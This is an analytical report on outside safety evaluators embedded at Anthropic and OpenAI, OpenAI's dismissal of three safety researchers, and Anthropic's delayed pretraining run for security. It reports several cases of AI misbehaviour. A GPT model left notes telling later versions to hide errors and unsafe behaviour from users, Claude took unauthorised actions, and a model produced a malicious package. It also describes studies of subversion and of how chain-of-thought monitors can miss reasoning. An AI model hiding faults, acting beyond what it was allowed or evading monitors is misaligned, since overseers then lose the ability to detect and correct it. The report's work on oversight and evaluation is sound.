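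Evaluators can be independent even when the company they examine pays them. American banks fund the OCC through compulsory fees and can't withhold them because they dislike a finding. A levy on all frontier labs, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would work similarly. A voluntary fund might not protect independence, because labs could threaten to stop contributing. Pooling money would also still let each lab decide whom to admit, unless the rules prevented this.

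For now, METR's arrangement is much more independent than Faculty's. The fairest test of Anthropic's intentions would be whether Faculty eventually also gets the right to publish without approval, and whether Anthropic admits an evaluator that has criticised it harshly.

### Six people for a whole company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed the access but predicted that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, was more enthusiastic and called the agreement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

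Krell is right about the scale. The LinkedIn figures behind the count of signatures on July's employee letter imply that Anthropic had roughly 5,600 employees, more than 900 for each embedded evaluator. The company's AI agents also produce far more material than its employees do. METR can use its own agents to read this material, but the investigators at OpenAI found that such agents were often unreliable.

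A small team can still find widespread problems if it chooses what to examine at random. Suppose the six could check a random tenth of Anthropic's important safety decisions. If the company had broken its rules in 20 of all those decisions, the team would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one violation. If it had broken them only once, the chance would be 10%. So the team would probably discover that a rule is routinely ignored, but it could easily miss a single bad decision that leads to a disaster. Staff who bring problems to the evaluators would improve these odds, which is another reason to allow private conversations.

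Krell wants Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable, and to treat the present team's findings as those of a pilot. More evaluators could examine more of the company, but more people would then know its secrets. The team could instead concentrate on the three areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend and say plainly which parts of the company it hasn't examined. A later team or a different organisation would then look at other matters, such as how well Anthropic protects its weights.

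### When the evidence is the secret

A person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Choosing different evaluators or adding staff does not remove this overlap, and in November it kept readers from seeing most of the key evidence in METR's acceleration report.

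Excluding model architecture creates a different problem, because METR never sees that information and so can't use it in its analysis. For example, a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and the same chain-of-thought monitors would then miss more. METR might find this effect by testing the model, but would have a harder time predicting or explaining it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs give a specific reason whenever they refuse relevant information, and that evaluators have the same access as senior alignment researchers where the work calls for it. METR's access falls short of that standard if those researchers can see the architecture.

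METR's right to dispute redactions in public gives Anthropic a reason not to overuse them, since it would look bad if an evaluator it chose accused it of hiding something without good reason. But METR would have to make the accusation without describing the redacted evidence, and Anthropic could answer that publishing it would have been dangerous, so readers would have no way to tell who was right.

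Someone else would have to see the unredacted version. Charnock and colleagues propose that, in particularly serious cases, an evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body, under conditions agreed with the lab beforehand. They acknowledge that labs may be less willing to invite evaluators who can go to the government, and that this arrangement may be hard to set up while assessments remain voluntary. An agreement could at first allow such reports only for possible crimes and imminent threats to safety. That limit would exclude less urgent but important disputes, such as whether Anthropic was right to remove the evidence about how fast its research is speeding up.

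## OpenAI's dismissals and its four outside assessors

On 12 September, the day Amodei promised outside evaluators a lasting place inside Anthropic, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Reuters reported that OpenAI added days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI also wanted labs and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and it wanted labs to be able to protect sensitive information.

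OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. By then it had dismissed three of its own safety researchers, two of whom said they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. An employee who becomes worried about a training run can ask colleagues about it the same afternoon, whereas an assessor with an agreed scope may have to negotiate first.

### The three dismissals

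Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. Balesni and Korbak were known for their work on monitorability, which is how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

*The Wall Street Journal* first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. The newspaper's sources, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The researchers then published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI's research leaders replied on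 9 October. In their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

Korbak's account appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of the way he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said wrong or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

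Balesni gave a similar account of his exit call, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied ever doing so. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter said he had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

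So Balesni did share some material, and the disagreement may be about whether he removed enough or had permission. An employee can break a procedure without leaking a secret, so OpenAI's statement and Balesni's denial could both be true. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which information was involved, who received it or which rule each researcher broke, and it hasn't described the additional breach. Companies usually keep personnel matters private, sometimes for the employee's sake, but these employees were asking for specifics.

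The claim that OpenAI punished them for their views is also unproven. All three had recently expressed alarm in public while still working at OpenAI, and Korbak had posted that he was happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what the company did. This could be evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism, or that it eventually stopped tolerating it. thezvi notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but few of them can have known what OpenAI's investigation found.

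### What employees may tell an evaluator

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records matter, what a strange label means or why somebody switched off a test. Employees can't consult the legal department before every sentence, so they need to know beforehand how much they may say. Even if the evaluator has signed a non-disclosure agreement, an employee can still break an internal rule by telling them a secret. If the rules are vague and the penalty is dismissal, a sensible employee will say very little, and the evaluator won't know whether there was anything to report.

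Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside organisations, according to CNBC (2026). His account is second-hand, he is in a dispute with the company, and OpenAI rejected his characterisation. But employees could be afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because those who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it themselves.

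A lab can reduce this uncertainty by telling staff which subjects are off limits and letting them discuss the rest. Anthropic's agreement with METR works roughly like this. OpenAI instead restricts who may talk, and it requires a further step before an assessor can publish what an employee said. Choosing the speakers gives them some protection, since dismissing an employee for a conversation the company had arranged would be awkward. Korbak's experience, if he describes it accurately, suggests that this protection is limited, because he was OpenAI's official contact for METR and still lost his job over how he communicated with it.

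OpenAI's research leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. A written rule against firing employees for answering an assessor's questions in good faith would be more useful, particularly if it listed the exceptions.

### The four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its pilot assessors. Goodfire is a research lab specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. The table combines OpenAI's description, much of which thezvi quotes, with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

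| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question examined | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Did OpenAI's largest RL run produce misaligned behaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests after training, and what do they leave out? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? |
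| People | Six | Number not reported | Number not reported; OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers; number not reported |
| Length | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, authorised staff | Checkpoints, transcripts of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
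| Publication | Two reports, with redactions | Terms not reported | One report under Transluce's editorial control, with redactions | Findings as the work progresses |
| Exclusions | Claims, models and periods outside the agreed scope | Other training runs, in the first phase | Public results about internal-only models | None reported |

METR's assessment covers only one frontier RL run, but that run is well chosen. METR can now sample checkpoints from the run and read what the model did at different points, whereas it couldn't query the model in its August investigation. It also sets its own priorities within the run. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a broader test of its monitors, but the two sides haven't settled the scope. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI hasn't ended the relationship so far.

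OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope it gave METR is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. In October, METR had written that outside experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

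Transluce has published the clearest terms. It takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

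The main weakness is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one of these models. If it behaved like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, Transluce could warn the committee but couldn't publish the result. The ban protects unreleased research, but it also hides findings about models that outsiders can't otherwise examine.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software to monitor training runs, track down unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi also thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire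 for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired.

This work could do more for safety than a critical report, because Goodfire may catch a problem while OpenAI can still change the run. But the public learns little if Goodfire finds a fault and quietly helps to repair it. Analysing a model's internals requires white-box access, which OpenAI is giving to the assessor whose main job is to help the company.

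### How Apollo's findings become public

Apollo will investigate subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

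Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

Its first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the other three claims. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess.

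OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees and what it publishes. It may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. On the same principle, it may request redactions and have confidential material removed, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't have a conclusion removed because OpenAI dislikes it. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its findings and their ability to assess them.

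Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI provides an attestation (a formal confirmation). If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one internal model's monitor was off for nine days, during which the model tried to alter its successor's training data. This would contradict the third claim. Under the published rules, several things would have to happen before anyone outside OpenAI could read about it.

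1. Apollo checks whether OpenAI has authorised the engineer to talk. If the engineer isn't on the list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so the company may learn who wanted to talk.
2. Apollo looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the engineer. If the nine days fall within the agreed period, and the model's transcripts and the monitoring records confirm the story, Apollo needs no attestation.
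3. If the records are out of scope, or OpenAI withholds them for security reasons, Apollo asks for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the account, Apollo can publish it. Otherwise Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined, and that it therefore couldn't fully assess the third claim.
4. OpenAI reviews the draft. It can't strike out the conclusion that a model attempted subversion, but it could ask Apollo to remove the transcript and the details of the monitor. Apollo would then explain what the loss of this evidence means for readers.

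At best, the public gets a clear finding with some of the evidence missing. At worst, it learns that Apollo couldn't settle the question and that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The refusal would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI should decline to confirm a false rumour and might prefer not to confirm an embarrassing truth. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused. One refusal in 20 requests would mean little, but 15 would suggest that OpenAI was obstructing the review.

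There are good reasons for the attestation rule. Employees misremember things and repeat gossip, and an assessor that published an engineer's mistake would harm both the company and itself. A formal confirmation also makes OpenAI answerable for the statement, which could matter in court. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI that week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. But a lab facing a lawsuit also has more reason to refuse to confirm statements.

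The rule is most troubling for an employee who wants to report a problem that OpenAI would rather keep quiet. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for them to get company statements about things they learn informally. Both routes go through OpenAI, and after the October dismissals an employee might reasonably hesitate to have their name put forward. A confidential route to the Safety and Security Committee would help, as long as managers couldn't find out who had used it.

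Apollo would have trouble confirming some of the claims even without these restrictions, because it has to look for something that may never have happened. If it examined 10,000 randomly chosen sessions of internal use and found no subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, or about 300 attempts in a million sessions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a warning from researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. They are probably right, though one clear example of subversion would disprove the third claim, and Apollo has a fair chance of finding one if such attempts are common.

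### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI has not yet given anyone employee-like access. Transluce states in its announcement that its access "is not comparable" to that level, and Apollo calls its project a pilot towards embedded evaluations. The three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside assessors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised far more, and nobody had a good answer.

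Critics object that the pilots are short. That is a fair criticism of Transluce's six-week pilot but less so of Apollo's project. Six people working full time for four months would put in two person-years, nearly four times as much as METR spent measuring Anthropic's acceleration. The larger problem is that OpenAI can decide after each pilot ends whether to invite the assessors back, whereas Amodei promised "ongoing" access.

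The restrictions on contacts are more serious. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. These are probably Apollo and Transluce, judging by OpenAI's descriptions of their projects, which include researchers who can provide context. Von Arx pointed out that employees tell outside researchers what those researchers are missing. OpenAI's list of contacts is likely to leave out some of the people who know about problems the company has missed.

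Von Arx also noted that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack. An outsider who could read different teams' messages might have connected July's outage with the agents' message board, which the leaders handling the outage hadn't known about. But Slack would be one of the riskiest things to open, because it mixes conversations about safety with algorithmic secrets, customer problems and private matters. OpenAI could start with the channels where staff discuss incidents and monitoring, which would expose much less.

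thezvi's main objection is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary job. This is the most important gap, because the projects mainly study models and the tools for testing them. For example, nobody has an assignment to examine what evidence persuaded OpenAI to restart its largest RL run on 28 August, or whether the run met the company's new requirements. Transluce comes closest, since it can read safety case documents. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model.

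OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its protocols, developed with input from the assessors, cover on-site security, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

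The new terms improve on how OpenAI treated outside evaluators before. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Transluce now has editorial control subject to redactions, and Apollo has a written assurance that OpenAI won't remove findings for being unfavourable. Apollo and METR can study intermediate checkpoints, which outside evaluators rarely see.

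The lack of standards explains why OpenAI would start with pilots, but not why Altman promised more in September. OpenAI links the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. Those commitments are much weaker than Altman's pledge, and the agreements plausibly meet them. thezvi notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the pledge and worries that the company is quietly replacing it with the weaker commitments.

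Nobody can compel OpenAI to keep the pledge. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for such organisations. OpenAI endorsed both California bills, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, has expressed support for that part of the FRONTIER Act, CNBC reports. The nonprofit Fathom, which helped draft the federal bill, proposes that the government license the organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A licence could establish that an evaluator is competent and independent, but the evaluator would still need the lab's permission, or a legal right, to see internal records and talk to staff.

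## Anthropic's delayed training run and the cost of tighter security

Anthropic told investors about the delay to its next pretraining run in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, five weeks before Dario Amodei announced it in his November essay. The prospectus mentions the delay among the risks to the business. In a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic says it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month". The stated purpose was to protect model weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV.

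In his essay published on 30 November, Amodei gave a longer minimum delay, writing that pretraining had moved "from November to January", by at least six weeks, to improve alignment as well as security. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

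These dates allow for a delay of between six weeks (20 November to 1 January) and 13 weeks (1 November to 31 January). The essay doesn't name the model, but the details match so closely that it is safe to infer that both documents describe the same delay.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic disclosed the delay in October, and by Amodei's account the run wasn't due to start until November. Several reports nevertheless gave the impression that the company had stopped a run already under way. NDTV's headline said it had halted training, though the article described a delay to pretraining. Hindustan Times (2026) wrote that Anthropic wanted better protection "before continuing the training process". The confusion is understandable because the prospectus also mentioned a pause in some reinforcement learning that summer, which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized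 actions* (2026) had covered in September.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, made a different mistake and applied the six weeks to a model's release. The essay describes three separate holds:

| What Anthropic held back | Reason given | When the hold ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model | Time to improve security and alignment | January at the earliest |
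| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | No date reported; staff could make limited use of the model meanwhile |
| General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse not yet good enough for more capable models | When the filters improve |

The hold on releases is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic released. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. All were still available in December. Fable 5.2 was a general release. Mythos 5.2 went only to vetted organisations, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a repost of a hostile commentary. The hold must therefore have begun after 9 November or covered only models more capable than Fable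 5.2.

The second explanation fits Amodei's wording better, because he said the filters fell short of the standard that "more capable models require". He said only that the hold was recent and didn't name the launches it delayed. METR had seen scores for three unreleased models by late October, so Anthropic had models it could withhold, unless those were the ones it released in November.

Customers lost access to nothing they already had, and they will notice the pretraining delay only once the next model would have been due.

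### Why security work comes before pretraining

A thief can steal a model as soon as the lab saves its first useful checkpoint, so defences need to be ready when pretraining begins. Moving a run to a more secure cluster halfway through would also interrupt it. The weeks before pretraining are therefore a sensible time to tighten security.

The defences a lab needs depend on who it expects to attack. Each of RAND's five security levels assumes a stronger opponent:

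1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts.
3. Organised criminals and malicious insiders.
4. The ordinary operations of the most capable states.
5. The highest-priority operations of those states.

Anthropic's standard in 2025, ASL-3, was mainly meant to stop attackers below the level of a capable state. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that if the company couldn't put the required protections in place immediately, it had to find a temporary solution, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

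Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. One of its measures limited how quickly data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them through a slow connection, which gives the security team a chance to notice. Researchers rarely need to move a complete copy out, so the limit barely interferes with their work. But it does almost nothing to protect an algorithmic secret, because the secret may be short enough to fit into a paragraph.

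Anthropic's current policy recommends, but does not require, security at roughly RAND's fourth level, and neither of its two remaining promises to delay seems to have required the company to postpone this run. Anthropic therefore went further than it had to, though it also had a commercial interest in protecting its weights.

### What each measure asks of researchers

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur) gives the fullest account of the security work. The first two columns below summarise what Anthropic is doing and why, and the third is a judgement about how such measures usually affect research.

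| Measure | Purpose | Likely burden |
|---|---|---|
| Highly restricted clusters for training and running the most sensitive models | Make weights and the underlying technology harder to steal | Fewer people can inspect a run; others must request access or wait for results |
| More research in similarly secure environments | Protect algorithmic secrets | Less contact between teams, fewer tools, approvals for moving data |
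| In-house replacements for third-party software | Reduce dependence on outside code | Engineers must write and maintain what others used to supply |
| More than 18,000 internal security issues fixed | Close known weaknesses | Engineering time, and disruption when a fix changes a system that researchers use |
| Technical staff moved to safety and security | Speed up alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Fewer people for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference |

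The restricted clusters probably slow work less than the secure research environments do. A frontier run lasts for weeks or months, so waiting a day for permission to look at something makes little difference. But a researcher with a new idea may want to run several short experiments in a day. If an experiment takes two hours and the researcher then waits four hours for permission to move the results, each cycle takes three times as long. The delays therefore slow exploratory research most, and many of the secrets worth protecting come from that research.

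Replacing outside software with in-house code addresses the danger that Claude Mythos 5 demonstrated when real systems installed its malicious package. A lab that uses thousands of outside packages has to trust everyone who can update them. In-house code removes that risk but can have its own flaws, and fewer outsiders will look for them. Anthropic is using Claude to write the replacements faster, so it will also need to check Claude's work carefully.

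The figure of 18,000 fixes is hard to interpret, because a weak password on a test machine and an open route to the weights could each count as one issue. The fixes would have taken about 10 person-years at an hour each, or about 80 at a working day each. AI probably did much of the searching, since Amodei described the number as representative of what AI-driven vulnerability searches were finding across the industry. A Reuters report in The Straits Times says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix the issues. Some of that work probably came before the delay, since the run was at most a month late when Amodei published the figure.

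The staff transfers may slow Anthropic for longer than the delay itself. Rojas reports that dozens of people had already left the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams "for the indefinite future". At least 100 more are following, including senior technical team leaders. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, so 100 people are about 2% of the company. They are a much larger share of the teams that make its models more capable, though the size of those teams isn't public. If those 100 people stay away for a year, their teams will lose 100 person-years of work, four times the rough estimate for the spring security effort.

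Much of this work is for alignment, so tighter security doesn't account for all of it. Anthropic is improving its RL environments and pretraining data. Before using a significant new method in training, it now assesses whether the method is safe and whether staff could still monitor the resulting model. This adds an approval step to research and could mean giving up a method that makes training cheaper but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

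### How much research time do labs lose?

The evidence on lost research time is limited. Anthropic reported how many people it moved and how many issues it fixed, but these figures don't show how many experiments started late or never happened. Neither OpenAI's statement about cost and delays nor RAND's expectation of lower productivity included a measurement.

OpenAI also compartmentalized work on its o1 model. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI still finished the model, but that doesn't show how much the rule slowed the work.

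METR's work at Anthropic provides indirect evidence that a large, temporary security effort is compatible with rapid progress. METR found faster progress during a period that included both Anthropic's spring security effort and its freeze on changes to RL environments. However, progress might have been faster still without the security effort. Most of the people reassigned in the spring also came from product teams, while those moving now come from the teams that train the models.

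Security can also make outside evaluation more expensive. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs haven't delivered full employee-like access partly because protecting their intellectual property makes such access "expensive and annoying". This is an outsider's impression, but it fits the disputes over access and redaction at both labs.

A lab could measure the burden of tighter security fairly easily. It could record how long researchers wait for access, or count how many experiments each researcher completes before and after moving to a secure environment. If some teams move earlier than others, the lab could compare them with teams that haven't moved yet. METR could then publish the percentage change without revealing what anyone was working on.

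### The price of six weeks

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" compared with the few months that usually separate American labs. But according to Rojas, a footnote to the essay says that Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

A rough calculation supports him. According to RAND, better methods have historically halved the computing power a model needs every eight months. At that rate, six weeks of progress would reduce the requirement by about 11%, so a 13-week run would take about a week and a half less. If methods now improve twice as fast, it would take nearly three weeks less. Anthropic would still finish three to four and a half weeks later than planned, or later still if the staff transfers slow the smaller experiments.

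Anthropic can afford the delay. By June 2026 it held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, thezvi notes. It also has cloud computing contracts worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Delaying a run doesn't reduce that bill, but Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime.

Lost revenue is harder to estimate. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the quarter before. If the delay pushed back all of its growth by six weeks and growth continued at that rate, revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower than without the delay. The real effect is probably much smaller, because existing models and new customers also produce growth, although customers who switch to a rival while waiting may not come back.

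NDTV reports that the prospectus includes about 94 pages of risk factors, which warn that training pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. He also thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety, and concludes that it won't slow down unless its rivals do too. The delayed training run is a small exception, since Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals to agree.

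### What earlier delays cost

Amodei has claimed a larger sacrifice over Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can't check this because they don't know how far ahead the company was in February. A lab that withholds a model from customers loses sales immediately but can still use the model in its own research. The current delay is to pretraining, so Anthropic keeps selling its existing models, but the next one will arrive later.

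The Mythos case also shows why a delay needs good security. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced that the model was too dangerous for the public. If outsiders can access a withheld model, the lab loses sales without getting the full safety benefit of withholding it.

Anthropic's first delay may also have been its most expensive. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the original Claude and kept testing it privately instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a rush of investment. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei had hoped to avoid triggering a race, but one began anyway. He told the magazine that he suspected he had made the right choice, though it wasn't "totally clear-cut".

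Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about a week in February 2025 because safety staff worried that it could help someone make biological weapons. Amodei gave them time to test it while he was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. They concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared. Amodei called the delay "painful", according to Infobae, but it seems to have done no lasting commercial damage.

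The difference suggests that the cost of a delay depends heavily on what rivals release in the meantime. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Those models compete with Anthropic's current products. The more important comparison will come later in 2027, when the delayed Claude is ready and customers can compare it with what rivals have built by then.

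A delay may also benefit the company that makes it. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. If this is right, a visible delay could help Anthropic hire researchers and encourage rivals to copy the delay. But candidates have a reason to tell a safety-minded employer that they care about safety, so their stated reasons may exaggerate the effect.

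### What the share price can tell us

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared and closed at $106.45, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches took an early rise of about 7% as a sign that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost. Investors may well have thought so, but the share price is poor evidence for it.

First, the shares were already recovering. Anthropic had sold them at $83, and they fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. WPXI's figures imply that they were at $91.88 at the last close before the essay, about 24% above the low. Second, Tech Trenches acknowledges that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. The shares were up about 8% in early trading and about 11% shortly after one o'clock, so much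 of the gain came later in the day, as one would expect if those funds bought near the close.

Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month, so the price at which Anthropic sold its shares should already have reflected it. The new information in the essay included a somewhat longer minimum delay, a hold on some releases and a proposal for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Even without the other causes, nobody could tell from a single price which part of this news investors were reacting to.

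### Could it simply be a missed deadline?

One critic on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting this as "heroic moral restraint". The suspicion is reasonable, because schedules for large models often slip for ordinary reasons. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but that year Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* mentions no safety reason for the delay. An outsider who saw only that a model was late couldn't tell whether it was delayed for safety or for ordinary reasons.

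The prospectus is the best evidence against this accusation. People who buy shares in an American public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents, usually without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. In its filing, Anthropic disclosed the delay and said the reason was to protect weights. If it had really postponed the run because its software wasn't ready, that statement could have led to expensive lawsuits.

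Even with this liability, the delay could have had several causes, and Anthropic might honestly have used an unplanned slip to improve its security. The specific months and the statement that no incident was involved come from the essay. Shareholders who sued over the essay would generally have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly, which is much harder. So there is good evidence that Anthropic chose to delay the run, partly for security, but weaker evidence for exactly how long and for whether it had other reasons.

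The liability also doesn't help anyone judge when the delay should end. Tech Trenches objects that the delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and that only Anthropic decides what that means. Anthropic has a reason to be satisfied soon, since it loses part of its lead with every further week. It could answer the objection by publishing conditions before January. For example, it could promise not to start the run until an outside team had tried and failed to steal a dummy set of weights from the new clusters. METR or another evaluator could confirm the result without describing the defences. Without such conditions, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a start in January means that Anthropic has finished the security work or has decided that it can't wait any longer.

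## Waiting periods and capability thresholds as limits on pace

Anthropic has delayed a single training run, and it can end that delay whenever it likes. In November 2026, leaders at two labs also proposed standing rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to agree on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until they can understand and monitor their models better.

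### Fourteen days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 in law

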